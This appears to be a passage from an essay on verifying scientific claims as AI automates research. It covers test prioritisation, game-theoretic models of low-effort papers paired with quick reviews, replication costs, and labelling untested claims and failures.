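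Doubt is harder to measure. Forecasts of replication could be used to estimate it, but the forecaster's mistakes would then affect which claims are tested first. If the forecaster gives claim B a 1% chance of being wrong instead of 10%, B's priority falls from 4 to 0.4 and claim A moves ahead. If all the models share a blind spot, they will underestimate the doubt about claims in it, and the rule would test those claims last. A pipeline therefore also needs to test some claims at random, and can use the results to correct its estimates of doubt.

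The rule also assumes that the test would reveal any error in the claim. If it would reveal only half of the possible errors, the priority should be halved, and if it would reveal none, the money is better spent elsewhere.

### When cheap papers and cheap reviews sustain each other

Authors and reviewers may have little reason to adopt any of these measures. Liu and colleagues examine these incentives in a mathematical game published in November 2026. Authors choose between papers designed mainly to get accepted and exploratory research, which takes more resources. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and judging it quickly by signs such as polish or an automated score. Over time, both groups move towards whichever choice benefits them more.

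In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 unit to its author. A paper designed for acceptance costs 0.1 units to produce, and an exploratory paper costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of papers designed for acceptance and 65% of exploratory ones, while quick reviewers accept 65% and 45% respectively. The author's average payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost.

| | All reviewers careful | All reviewers quick |
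|---|---|---|
| Paper designed for acceptance | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Exploratory paper | 0.45 | 0.25 |

An author who switches to papers designed for acceptance gains −0.1 + 0.4y, where y is the share of reviews that are quick. This gain is positive once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. A reviewer who switches to quick reviewing gains −0.2 + 0.4x, where x is the share of authors who write papers designed for acceptance. This gain rises with x because such papers add to the workload, and it is positive once more than half of authors write them.

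Each group's choice therefore reinforces the other's. Depending on where it starts, a research community usually ends up with either exploratory work and careful reviews or low-effort papers and quick reviews. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart by counting publications. But if an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted low-effort paper 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first case and 0.39 in the second.

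Liu and colleagues then suppose that an institution pays for careful assessments of a fraction a of papers, which decide whether those papers are accepted. The author's gain from switching becomes −0.1 + 0.4(1 − a)y. Even if all the remaining reviews are quick, exploratory work is better for the author once the institution assesses more than 75% of papers. Alternatively, the institution can pay reviewers for careful work, as long as the payment exceeds 0.2 units, the most a reviewer can gain by being quick.

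The reward can be temporary. In a community where 80% of authors write papers designed for acceptance and 80% of reviews are quick, a reward of 0.3 has to continue for 43 units of the model's time, which do not correspond to months or years. By then, enough people have changed for careful reviewing and exploratory work to sustain each other. If the reward stops earlier, the community returns to quick reviews and papers designed for acceptance.

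All these parameters are invented, so 75% is not a recommendation. It is high partly because an audit in this model only replaces a quick review with a careful one, and failing it is no worse for the author than an ordinary rejection. Liu and colleagues also give a formula for a bonus for exploratory results that later checks confirm, though they did not simulate it. If only 10% of papers were audited, a bonus of more than 0.26 units would be enough.

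In a variation particularly relevant to automated research, an author can write two papers designed for acceptance in the time that one exploratory study takes. Together, the two papers bring in 0.70 units even when every reviewer is careful, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper. Auditing every submission would not change this, because audits are careful reviews, but limiting submissions would. ICLR has set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027 because the growth in submissions has begun to strain its review system.

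Achim reaches a related conclusion with a different model. Editors can partly judge researchers by the ambition of their projects, because weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate. AI makes imitation easier, so editors have to use more of their reviewers' time to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if editors make the best possible decisions. Achim suggests better checking tools and submission fees that depend on a project's scope. Fees would discourage imitation, but they would also burden good researchers who have little money.

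Neither model shows that cheap research is bad in itself. In Achim's model, making papers cheaper to produce does no harm if editors can observe quality directly. In the game by Liu and colleagues, the community with cheap papers produces more value than the other community if each accepted paper is worth 1.2 instead of 0.6. Finding out what such papers are worth would require testing some of them.

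### Whether testing would cost too much time

Slow tests could cancel much of the benefit of automation. The system described by Wehr and colleagues took an average of 17 hours and $114 to complete a study, but paying the participants in its experiment cost about $4,500. Biological tests can take far longer than writing the paper. If a pipeline had to repeat every experiment before using the result, its speed and cost would depend almost entirely on the tests. Checking already takes up some of the time that AI saves. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who reported saving time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output.

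*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) gives this argument some support from a simulation. A community of researchers runs 100 studies at a time, and about nine of the hypotheses are true. With an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, about 12 studies come out positive. Researchers either replicate all of these before publishing, or publish at once and leave the community to replicate only the results that attract interest, roughly the most cited tenth.

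Both policies found the same number of true and interesting effects. Replicating everything took about ten more studies, or 10% of the total effort, mostly on results that nobody used. When a perfect theory guided the choice of hypotheses, more studies came out positive and the extra effort rose to nearly 40%.

The difference could be much larger for AI. The simulation assumes that an original study and a replication take equal resources. If the original takes 1 unit and the replication 40, running 100 studies and replicating all 12 positive results takes 580 units. Replicating only a tenth of those results reduces the total to about 148.

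This is a good argument against testing every result, but not against testing some of them. Under both policies, the community replicated the results it cared about. A pipeline can do the same by testing a random sample of its output and running further tests on the claims that other results depend on most. It would have to test sooner than human scientists do, because citations build up over years, whereas software could base hundreds of results on one claim within days.

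Testing also doesn't have to delay the work. Suppose a project has five steps, each building on the last, and each step takes one day to complete and 30 days to test. Testing every step before starting the next takes 155 days. If the pipeline continues while the tests run, it produces a provisional answer after 5 days and a fully tested one after 35. If the first step fails its test, the project loses a few days of computing and has to start again. That risk is worth taking when mistakes are easy to undo, but not if, for example, patients have already received a drug based on the provisional answer.

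### Marking what nobody has tested

Research that builds on results before they are tested needs a record of which ones are provisional. Lewandowsky and Oberauer recommend publishing findings before replication but marking them as preliminary. Liu and colleagues propose attaching evidence to individual claims instead of whole papers, in a public record that researchers update as new tests come in. An automated pipeline could exclude untested claims as premises, or mark every result that relies on one as provisional.

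A complete ban on building on unreplicated claims would stop most research, because scientists have never replicated most published claims. It is more practical to label these claims as unreplicated and pass the label on to any work that relies on them. When a claim fails, software can then list everything that depends on it. But labels are easy to lose. If another laboratory's paper restates the claim without its label, a model that reads that paper will treat the claim as established.

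Choosing training data requires more caution because developers cannot easily remove a false claim once a model has learned it. But leaving out everything untested would discard most of the scientific literature. It could also make existing biases worse if researchers mainly test claims that already look promising. Lee argues that models already learn an overly optimistic picture of science because journals publish so few failures. He wants researchers to publish more failures and label each one as a flawed method, a sound experiment that found no effect, or a case where nobody can tell which.

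There is some evidence that data on failures helps models predict results. Lee cites a study in which a language model predicted chemical reactions more accurately after its developers added failed reactions to the training data. It is still a conjecture that labeling failures with their causes makes a difference. Lee has designed an experiment that would give models the records of past clinical trials, with and without the causes of failure, and ask them to predict the outcomes of other trials, but he has not yet run it.
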